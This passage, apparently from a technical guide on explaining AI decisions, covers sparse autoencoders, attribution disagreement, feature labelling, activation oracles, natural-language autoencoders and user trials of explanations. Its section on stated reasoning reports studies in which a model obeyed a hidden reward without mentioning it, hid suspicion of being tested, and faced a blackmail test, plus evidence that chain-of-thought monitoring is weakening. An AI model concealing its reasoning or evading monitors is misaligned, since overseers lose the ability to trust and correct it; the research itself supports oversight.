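The last row shows a problem with relying on interventions alone, because the partly random autoencoders supported targeted edits just as well as fully trained ones. But half of each autoencoder had trained as usual, and in one version the "random" directions could turn by up to 37 degrees during training. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the measures than against sparse autoencoders.

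The same researchers also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known internal features, some much rarer than others, and trained four designs of autoencoder on it to see how many of the features each would recover. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so an autoencoder is likely to miss a rare feature, which might be the one an auditor is looking for.

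On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, fine-tuning (further training) and rewording the prompt often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. A finding that works less well than these alternatives may still be true, but an engineer has little reason to use it for steering.

### When attribution methods disagree

Two reasonable methods sometimes give different explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often run into conflicts. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. Nearly all of them thought the sizes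 of the shares assigned to input variables were not comparable between methods, so they looked at the top variables, their order and their signs.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest compares the top *k* input variables in two explanations:

agreement = (number of variables in both lists) ÷ *k*

Stricter versions of the measure count a variable only if it also has the same position or sign in both lists. The researchers applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. On news articles, where each word is an input variable, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On data about criminal defendants, which had seven input variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. The simple measure overstated agreement on this dataset because any two lists of five variables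 out of seven must share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6.

On images, how well explanation methods agreed depended on whether they ranked regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked regions in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In general, methods seemed to disagree more as the number of input variables and the complexity of the model increased.

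The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from academia and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and a method called Gradient × Input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence about the model being explained. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because it favours plausible explanations, even if they are not faithful to the model. For example, if a model has learned to penalise applicants for something absurd, the explanation that reveals this will seem wrong.

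Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about day-to-day work described either an arbitrary rule for resolving conflicts or no method, but only 14 people responded. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two tried to measure faithfulness.

When two explanations conflict, they may both be true, because methods can measure different things, just as different comparison groups give different shares. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce some confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. It is usually better to go back to the reader's question and test the answer on the model.

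### What an attribution cannot tell you

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a correctly computed attribution can still leave the reader's question unanswered. The proof covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method assigns each input variable a share, and the shares add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for the comparison group. In a linear method, if the model adds up a separate contribution from each variable, each variable's share depends only on its own contribution.

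Take two invented models that score applicants on income alone. The comparison group consists of two people, who earn €20,000 and €60,000.

| Income | €20,000 | €25,000 | €30,000 | €35,000 | €60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 80 |
| Score from model B | 40 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 80 |

In both models, the comparison group's average score is 60 and an applicant earning €30,000 scores 50. Income is the only input variable, so completeness fixes its share at 50 − 60 = −10. An applicant who reads "income: −10" will probably conclude that earning more would help. Another €5,000 would raise her score to 55 under model A but lower it to 45 under model B, which might have learned its dip from a few unusual borrowers.

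A share of zero can mislead too. If model A's score rises by one point per €1,000 at every income level, someone on €40,000 scores exactly 60. Income then gets a share of 0, although every extra €1,000 would add a point.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is a general problem. Suppose somebody uses attributions to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near one case, such as a score that rises with income. Let the sensitivity be the chance of detecting the behaviour that the procedure can guarantee when it is present, and the specificity the chance it can guarantee of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. Then, for any procedure that looks only at the attribution,

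sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem applies to types of model flexible enough to include pairs like A and B, such as neural networks. It concerns guarantees, so it does not mean every attribution misleads. If the applicant knew her bank's model was a straight line, she could work out the direction from her share.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in practice. They trained neural networks on five small tables of data and three collections of images, then checked whether attributions could show which way to change an input variable and whether the model responded to that variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but not on the images. The researchers cite a study of cancer trials as an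 example of people drawing such conclusions from attributions in serious work. Its authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. For the applicant above, one more run at €35,000 settles the matter. When nobody knows where a response might appear, the engineer can try *n* random values of the variable. The chance of detecting a response is then

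1 − (1 − 2*ε* / *Lδ*)ⁿ

where *ε* is the smallest change in output that matters, *δ* is how far the variable may move, and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply with the number of variables, however. To find out whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels on an X-ray, the same calculation requires about 20,000 runs. That may be affordable for an engineer checking a model before release, but probably not for every customer who asks a question.

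### Explanations from an interested party

These checks work best when whoever produces the explanation wants it to be true. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts an engineer debugging her own model with a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who might challenge it. The bank would rather give an explanation that nobody can dispute, and it has many to choose from because it picks the explanation method, the settings, the comparison data, and which of several equally accurate models to use.

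Each choice can change the explanation considerably. On a standard set of German credit records, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. In a test on a typical applicant, fewer than half of the explanations that held for one model also held for another. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their Shapley values could differ even where the predictions matched. A bank could choose whichever explanation suited it without saying anything false. A provider can also deliberately make an explanation look harmless.

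Randomisation and similar checks can expose a method that ignores the model, but Bordt and colleagues argue that they cannot show which of the remaining methods gives the correct explanation, because a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. To check whether a bank's explanations relate to its model at all, an outside examiner must be able to run the model on inputs she chooses. They say that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups.

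This is good advice for an examiner with access to the model, but an applicant normally has none. She can still use the bank's explanation as a lead to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the bank treated her properly.

### When the explanation is true and the decision may be wrong

An explanation can be faithful to a model that has made a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what would show that a particular decision was wrong. They judge a loan decision by the lender's own standard. If a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds a threshold, a refusal is wrong when the true chance for people with the applicant's real data is above that threshold.

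Suppose a counterfactual explanation states that the bank would have approved an applicant if her income had been €100 higher. She may object that such a small difference should not matter. If she is right, either the refusal or the hypothetical approval is a mistake, but nothing shows which. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This odd result suggests that the model's estimates are wrong for somebody like her, though her own refusal could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts between an explanation and a person's intuition establish only that the model makes an error somewhere near that person's case, even when the intuition is sound. They reach a similar result for Anchors, a method that gives a rule under which the output almost always stays the same. Their proofs do not cover SHAP, although they expect the conclusion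 to extend to other methods.

Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak evidence for reversing a decision, but it may be enough to start a dispute. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability in terms of information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and a suspicion can lead someone to make that demand.

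Two of the three kinds of stronger evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues propose are incorrect data and relevant evidence that the model never received. Incorrect data, such as an income typed without its last zero, counts only if correcting it changes the output. A student accused of cheating provides the second kind when she produces her early drafts.

The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains ten models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the seed, and seven refuse an applicant while three approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least three models are wrong, so a model picked at random from the ten had at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. This gives the bank a specific reason to have a person review her refusal, though it does not prove that the refusal was a mistake.

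## Putting a model's internals into words

A finding can pass every check and still be useless to most readers because it is a list of numbers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers at every layer. Researchers call each list an activation. A loan officer cannot read an activation, so it needs a description in words, which another language model now usually writes. The description will leave out most of what the activation contained and may add things that were never there.

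### Labels for internal features

A sparse autoencoder splits activations into internal features, but it does not name them, and there may be a million. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a program that names them in three steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text (they used 10 million tokens) and record where each internal feature is active.
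2. Show a language model some passages that activate the feature, with the relevant words marked, and ask for a short description. They used 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and put the cost at $200 per million features.
3. Give the description and some new passages to a language model and ask which of them activate the feature. The label's score depends on how often the answers are right.

Each step loses information. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 15% never became active in the sample, so there were no passages to base their labels on. If a feature responds to something 100 tokens earlier, its label will miss the cause, because the labelling model receives only 32 tokens. The choice of passages in the second step matters most, as an invented case illustrates.

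Suppose a bank's language model reads the letters that come with loan applications. One of its internal features is active in 100 of 1,000 letters that the bank has set aside for testing. The ten letters that activate it most strongly all describe redundancies, so the labelling model proposes "has lost a job". Two figures show how well a label fits:

precision = letters that fit the label and activate the feature ÷ all letters that fit the label

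recall = letters that fit the label and activate the feature ÷ all letters that activate the feature

| Label | Letters that fit | Of these, feature active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Has lost a job" | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| "Has suddenly lost income" | 110 | 95 | 86% | 95% |
| "Writes about money" | 900 | 100 | 11% | 100% |

The first label fits all of the top ten letters but misses 60 others, which describe illnesses, divorces and failed businesses. It would get a perfect score on a test that used only the strongest examples. The third label misses nothing, but it fits almost every letter.

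Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the top passages were concise but failed to cover the rest, while labels based on passages from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two, using up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the range. It also tests labels on harder negatives, which are passages where a similar feature is active but the labelled one is not. Without them, the label "finance" could score well for a feature that responds only to mortgages, because few random passages are about finance.

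A good score can exaggerate a label's precision on ordinary text, because tests often use roughly equal numbers of active and inactive passages. In ordinary text, a typical feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. A label that fits every active passage and only 1% of inactive ones would have a precision of about 99% in a test with 50 of each. If 100 of a million ordinary passages were active, the same label would fit those 100 and about 10,000 inactive ones, so its precision would be about 1%. Scores also depend heavily on how the test is built. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variation to choices in the labelling procedure.

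A label can also name the right concept for a feature that responds to it unreliably. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with high label scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Poorly matched texts don't explain the failures, since people judged 79% of a sample of texts that didn't activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. Only a minority of features miss this much, but an auditor who searches for "harmful requests" can't tell from the label whether she has found one of them.

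A feature may also respond less reliably in some languages or scripts without its label indicating this. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) found two such gaps in features that had labels describing a meaning and responded to both an English sentence and its Russian translation. These features missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, though the way he selected them probably inflates that figure. They also missed Serbian sentences in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin script, and the selection does not affect that comparison.

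One remedy is to look for counterexamples to a label before relying on it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) has a language model write texts that fit the proposed description of a "reasoning" feature but contain no reasoning, along with paraphrases of real reasoning that might fail to activate the feature. A bank could test a label about job loss in the same way, using letters about lost umbrellas and letters that describe a redundancy without using the word.

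These tests all concern what activates a feature, but a reader may care more about what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covered the texts that activated it. For such features, they change the feature's activity while the model writes, then measure whether the resulting text makes the label easier to guess. This gives evidence of the feature's effect, which a label based on matching texts does not provide.

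### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. An investigator might give it the activations from a conversation and ask, "Is the model hiding something?"

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made their oracle by further training a copy of the model under study on about a million examples with known answers. In some examples, the oracle answered questions about instructions the model had received, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words just before or after those that produced the activations it was given.

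They tested the oracles on models with secrets. Some models hinted at a secret word but never used it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. They also trained models on invented biographies and then gave them only a person's name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the publicly available models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The answers were not in the text, so the oracles must have got some of them from the activations, although most of their answers were wrong.

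Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer anyway because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. An oracle may also take its answer from the question. When researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained their own oracles, simple changes of wording moved test scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

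A correct answer can also be less informative than it looks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that, in which case the investigator could have read the text instead. A "no" is only weak evidence that the activation lacks the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and its title refers to blind spots for particular concepts.

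### Descriptions without a question

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first writes a few short paragraphs about an activation. The second sees only the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation, and the first earns a higher reward the closer the result is to the original. The researchers measured success as

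1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

so that 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. Their finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward does not require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text became gibberish while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on examples by Claude Opus 4.5, which read ordinary texts and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The finished autoencoders still write in the style of those examples, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

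The descriptions can help researchers find the cause of a model's faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

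In another test, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the second model to turn the edit into a change in the activation. Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but the result is evidence that the description captured something Claude was using.

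The details are much less reliable. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for publicly available models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave him three different names, all wrong.

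Still, a different language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions evidently carried a lot of information about the activations, even though they got most of the particulars wrong. Lek and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders and found that the descriptions included more invented details as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of invention. An unsupported claim can still be accurate about the model, which may be predicting words that have not appeared yet, but this cannot explain why the descriptions gave one singer three different names.

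Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training target is at fault. To rebuild an activation, the second model only needs enough information to identify it, which even a false description can provide. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result that fits this argument. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that its texts could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

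Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made descriptions substantially more accurate by rewarding claims that the source text confirmed and penalizing those it contradicted. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague claims are hard to refute. They therefore used it only for a short phase at the end.

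Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and checking claims against the text where possible. In their tests, general claims were true more often than specific ones, and repeated claims more often than isolated ones. But they could measure this only for claims about the text. Nobody has ground truth for a claim such as "the model suspects a trick", which is the kind an auditor most wants to read. Such claims are hypotheses, and the Russian case shows what it takes to confirm one.

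### Turning attributions into prose

An attribution is much easier to put into words than an activation, since it already consists of named input variables and their shares. Banks are experimenting with language models for this, as Evite and colleagues reported, and the prose can still go wrong. Take the invented applicant who scored 50 when she needed 60. Compared with the average applicant, her income cost her 20 points, her missed payment 9, and her five years at her address 3. A language model might turn these figures into the following letter:

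> We refused your application mainly because of your low income. Your missed payment played a smaller part, and we would have refused you even without it. Your short time at your address also suggests that your circumstances are unstable.

The first sentence matches the attribution but omits the comparison with the average applicant that the attribution depends on. The second sentence is false, because she would have scored 65 with a clean record. The third gives stability as a reason, but the credit model only counts the years and does not represent stability.

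A program can catch wrong numbers, signs and rankings by comparing the letter with the attribution. Asking a second language model to recover the shares from the letter alone would automate this check, but it has the same weakness as a natural-language autoencoder, which makes the same round trip. The second model would correctly recover that all three variables counted against her, with income first and address last, and the letter would pass with both errors in it.

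It is safer to settle the content before a language model starts writing. The bank can compute the shares, rerun the credit model for any "what if" it wants to mention, and let the language model choose only the wording. Somebody should then trace each claim in the letter to one of those results and delete any that has no source. For a model with three input variables, a fixed template would work with less risk.

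### The model's own stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. How much to trust it depends partly on whether the model needed it to reach the answer. If a model cannot multiply two long numbers without writing down the intermediate steps, those steps are probably part of the calculation. The written reasoning may have had little to do with the answer if the model could have answered without it. This seems more likely when a model refuses a loan, because it can reach a yes or no without writing anything first.

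Researchers usually test a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint. A bank could add the line "A colleague has already rejected this applicant" to a file and see whether the model's decision changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the colleague. Models often fail these tests. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the autoencoder's descriptions did mention it. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

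A hint test has one known cue and one expected effect, so a model may learn to report hints without becoming more honest about anything else. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints and by only 2 on more general questions. They looked instead for odd behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In models that reason in writing, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the reasoning, and some where the reasoning was unfaithful.

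A model's internals may also show a suspicion of being tested that its written text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in 16 sets of test conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. In ten sets, the autoencoder's descriptions showed it in more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned it. But in a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the text revealed the suspicion more often than the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only fifty tokens from each long response and mostly missed the relevant part. Investigators should read both the descriptions and the text when they can.

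Stated reasoning is still useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it a promising but imperfect way to spot an intention to misbehave, and warn that future training could destroy it. Later evidence supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, and that some common kinds of training can increase models' control over what those steps contain. OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve, though it calls its measures of both abilities imperfect.

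The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected. Explaining a decision is more demanding than catching misbehaviour, because a single incriminating sentence is enough to catch a model, while a refused applicant needs the actual reason. If a model's stated reasoning is becoming less dependable for catching misbehaviour, a bank has little basis for offering it to an applicant as an explanation.

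### What the sentence should keep

Whichever method produces the sentence, the writer should report how strong the evidence is. Labels come with scores, but people who quote the labels usually leave the scores out. An oracle's answers sound equally confident whether they are good or bad. "Right in 95 of 110 new letters" is more useful than "probably" because the reader can decide whether that accuracy is good enough for her purpose.

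The sentence also needs a scope. A label tested only on English news articles should include that restriction. Otherwise, someone may use it in a monitor that misses the same content in Serbian. An attribution should likewise include its comparison group and the version of the model that produced it.

Readers are most likely to misjudge what caused a model's behaviour. A feature labelled "lost income" may be active whenever the bank refuses someone and still have no influence on the refusal. *Would This Change Your Answer?* examined natural-language autoencoders' descriptions in cases where an edit to the prompt had changed a model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited element and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases, leaving readers to infer the connection. Neither these descriptions nor two other kinds of tool helped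 an AI agent predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that accurate tool output did not always help an investigating agent.

A causal claim needs an experiment, which can be simple. Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that adds a random number to a minimum. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two settings were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". With that result, a writer can state that the names caused most of the errors and give the numbers.

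For the bank's internal feature, a label such as "job loss" would fit in a chart, but an auditor who has to decide whether the model treats people in difficulty fairly needs something more like this (the figures are again invented):

> This internal feature is usually active when an applicant describes a sudden loss of income, including through illness or divorce. In a test on 1,000 new letters, that description fitted 95 of the 100 letters that activated the feature and 15 of the 900 that did not. When we switched the feature off, 12 of 40 refusals became approvals, and decisions on 200 letters that mentioned no loss of income stayed the same. The feature therefore contributes to some refusals. We tested only letters in English.

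## Testing whether an explanation changes decisions

An explanation can be accurate about the model, clear and suited to its readers, and still leave their decisions unchanged or make them worse. Testing for this means comparing the decisions people make with and without the explanation.

Few researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database of published papers and preprints and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned something like a user test or an interview in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method on people. The search must have missed studies that described their tests in other words, and Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure of about 11% at three leading conferences suggests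 that the true share is higher. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times their count, the share would be only 7%.

Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many tests measured little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. Students often stood in for the pilots, doctors or security experts the system was meant for.

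### Three groups

Suppose a bank wants to know whether attributions help its loan officers judge who will repay. It takes old loans whose outcomes it knows, and leaves out refused applications because nobody can say whether those applicants would have repaid. It then randomly assigns officers to three groups. The first group sees only the applications. The second, the AI-only control, also sees the model's prediction. The third sees the applications and the prediction, and also an attribution.

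| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AI-only control against no AI | Does the model's advice help? |
| Explanation against AI-only control | Does the explanation add anything to the advice? |
| Explanation against no AI | Does the whole package help? |

A trial of an explanation needs a control group that sees the AI's recommendation without the explanation. Otherwise, any benefit from the recommendation is attributed to the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. Participants without AI were right 46% of the time, those with a simulated AI's recommendation 68%, and those who also saw an explanation 74%. Without the recommendation-only group, the explanation would appear to add 28 percentage points instead of 6. The 6-point difference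 is itself uncertain because that group had only 19 people, although the researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

The bank should also score the model by itself on the same loans. The simulated AI in the food experiment was right 75% of the time, so people who had its advice and explanations did no better than the AI alone.

### The task, the people and the cases

Many studies replace the decision with a proxy task in which participants only predict the model's output. This measures simulatability, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call simulatability a minimal requirement because an explanation that doesn't help people predict the model is unlikely to improve their decisions. That seems slightly too strong, since a loan officer can spot a mistyped income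 in an explanation without being able to predict anything else the model does.

Success on a proxy task is weak evidence that an explanation improves decisions. Buçinca and colleagues also ran a proxy version of their food experiment with two forms of explanation, one showing four similar plates and the other listing the main ingredients the AI had recognised. People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both (64%), and most trusted the AI with the similar plates more. In the real task, most trusted the one with the ingredient lists more. Yet when the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants found the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, a gap that the proxy results had not indicated.

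The researchers suspect that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a real decision can skip it. Thinking aloud may also force people to study it. Eleven people thought aloud while making the real decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people did in the proxy task.

The choice of participants matters too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI, and twenty used lay participants. A layperson judging loan applications is unlikely to know that a local employer is about to close, so he is less likely than a loan officer to catch the model's mistakes.

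Real users are harder to recruit because they have to take time from their regular work. Fraud analysts did this for a trial described in an article on AIhub, a website about AI research. The trial tested three popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, and none improved the analysts' decisions over the baseline. For their next project, the researchers started with a proxy task and stand-ins for the experts. This is a sensible way to find confusing displays before taking up experts' time, as long as the experts still do the final test.

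In most of the trials that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an initial judgment, then saw the advice and could change their minds. Without that initial judgment, nobody can tell whether an officer who agrees with the model followed it or would have refused the loan anyway. But committing to an answer may make people examine the advice more critically. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made their best final decisions when they had to decide before seeing the advice. If the bank's officers will see the prediction immediately in their daily work, the trial should include a group that does too.

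A trial also needs enough cases where the model is wrong. If the model is right nine times out of ten, an officer who judges 20 loans will see about two errors, too few to show whether the explanation helps her catch them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from a model that was normally right 86% of the time. They selected the reviews so that the model was wrong about half of them. Such a trial can show how people respond to good and bad advice, but its final accuracy doesn't predict accuracy in everyday use.

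### Sample size and preregistration

A trial with too few people can easily miss a real effect. When comparing the average scores of two groups, a rough rule for the number of people needed in each is

*n* ≈ 12.4 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, a measure of how much people differ, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many people, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points and aimed for 50 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points. To detect half that difference, they would have needed 200 per group.

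Sample size matters because explanations add little to AI-only advice on average, according to the pooled results in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). Yet *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that only 26 of 220 papers with user studies justified their sample size. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) justified its own by calculating that it needed about 53 people in each of six groups to detect a medium-sized effect.

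A bank with only 60 loan officers cannot fill groups of 200. It could instead have each officer judge some loans with explanations and others without, in random order. Comparing each officer with herself makes differences between officers matter less, but what she learns from the explanations may affect how she judges the loans without them.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analysis before collecting data. Otherwise researchers could look through accuracy, speed, trust and a dozen subgroups, then report whichever result favours the explanation. They should also state in advance how large a difference would matter, because "no significant difference" can mean either that the explanation made no meaningful difference or that the study was too small to detect one.

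In a preregistered study by Baer and colleagues, participants used heatmaps to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. The heatmaps overlapped the region that decided the AI's answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The researchers had decided that a drop in accuracy of ten percentage points, or two extra errors in 20, would matter. Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and the data ruled out a drop of ten, though people were already close to guessing at 70% and had little accuracy left to lose. Reducing it from 100% to 85% lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, but the plausible range ran from a drop of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only the first result is evidence that the difference was too small to matter.

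### Why ratings mislead

Researchers still ask people what they think of an explanation, which is easier than measuring their decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured perceived understanding and perceived trust. Both rose among its 128 participants when a language model explained the charts they were looking at, but this does not show that any of them would have made a better decision.

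People may prefer an explanation that helps them less. In the real version of the food task, 63% of participants preferred the AI with ingredient lists and 68% found it more helpful, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. Explanations can also make a bad system seem more capable. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), participants saw a system answer questions about pictures incorrectly and rated its abilities higher when it explained those answers.

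Ratings of one's own understanding have a further problem, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they understand how things like crossbows and tides work until they have to explain them, and then lower their estimates. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same effect in 107 people recruited online, who studied a model's predictions of which borrowers would default. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at five points:

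| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After exploring Shapley values | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions about its predictions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

On average they answered 2.66 questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. A study that stopped at the second rating would have reported a success. But some of the early rise in ratings may have come from spending longer with the model, because everyone saw the predictions before the explanations.

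Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with people's ability to predict the AI only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole predicted it only slightly better than chance. Ratings were therefore least informative when the explanation was false, which is when a warning would be most useful.

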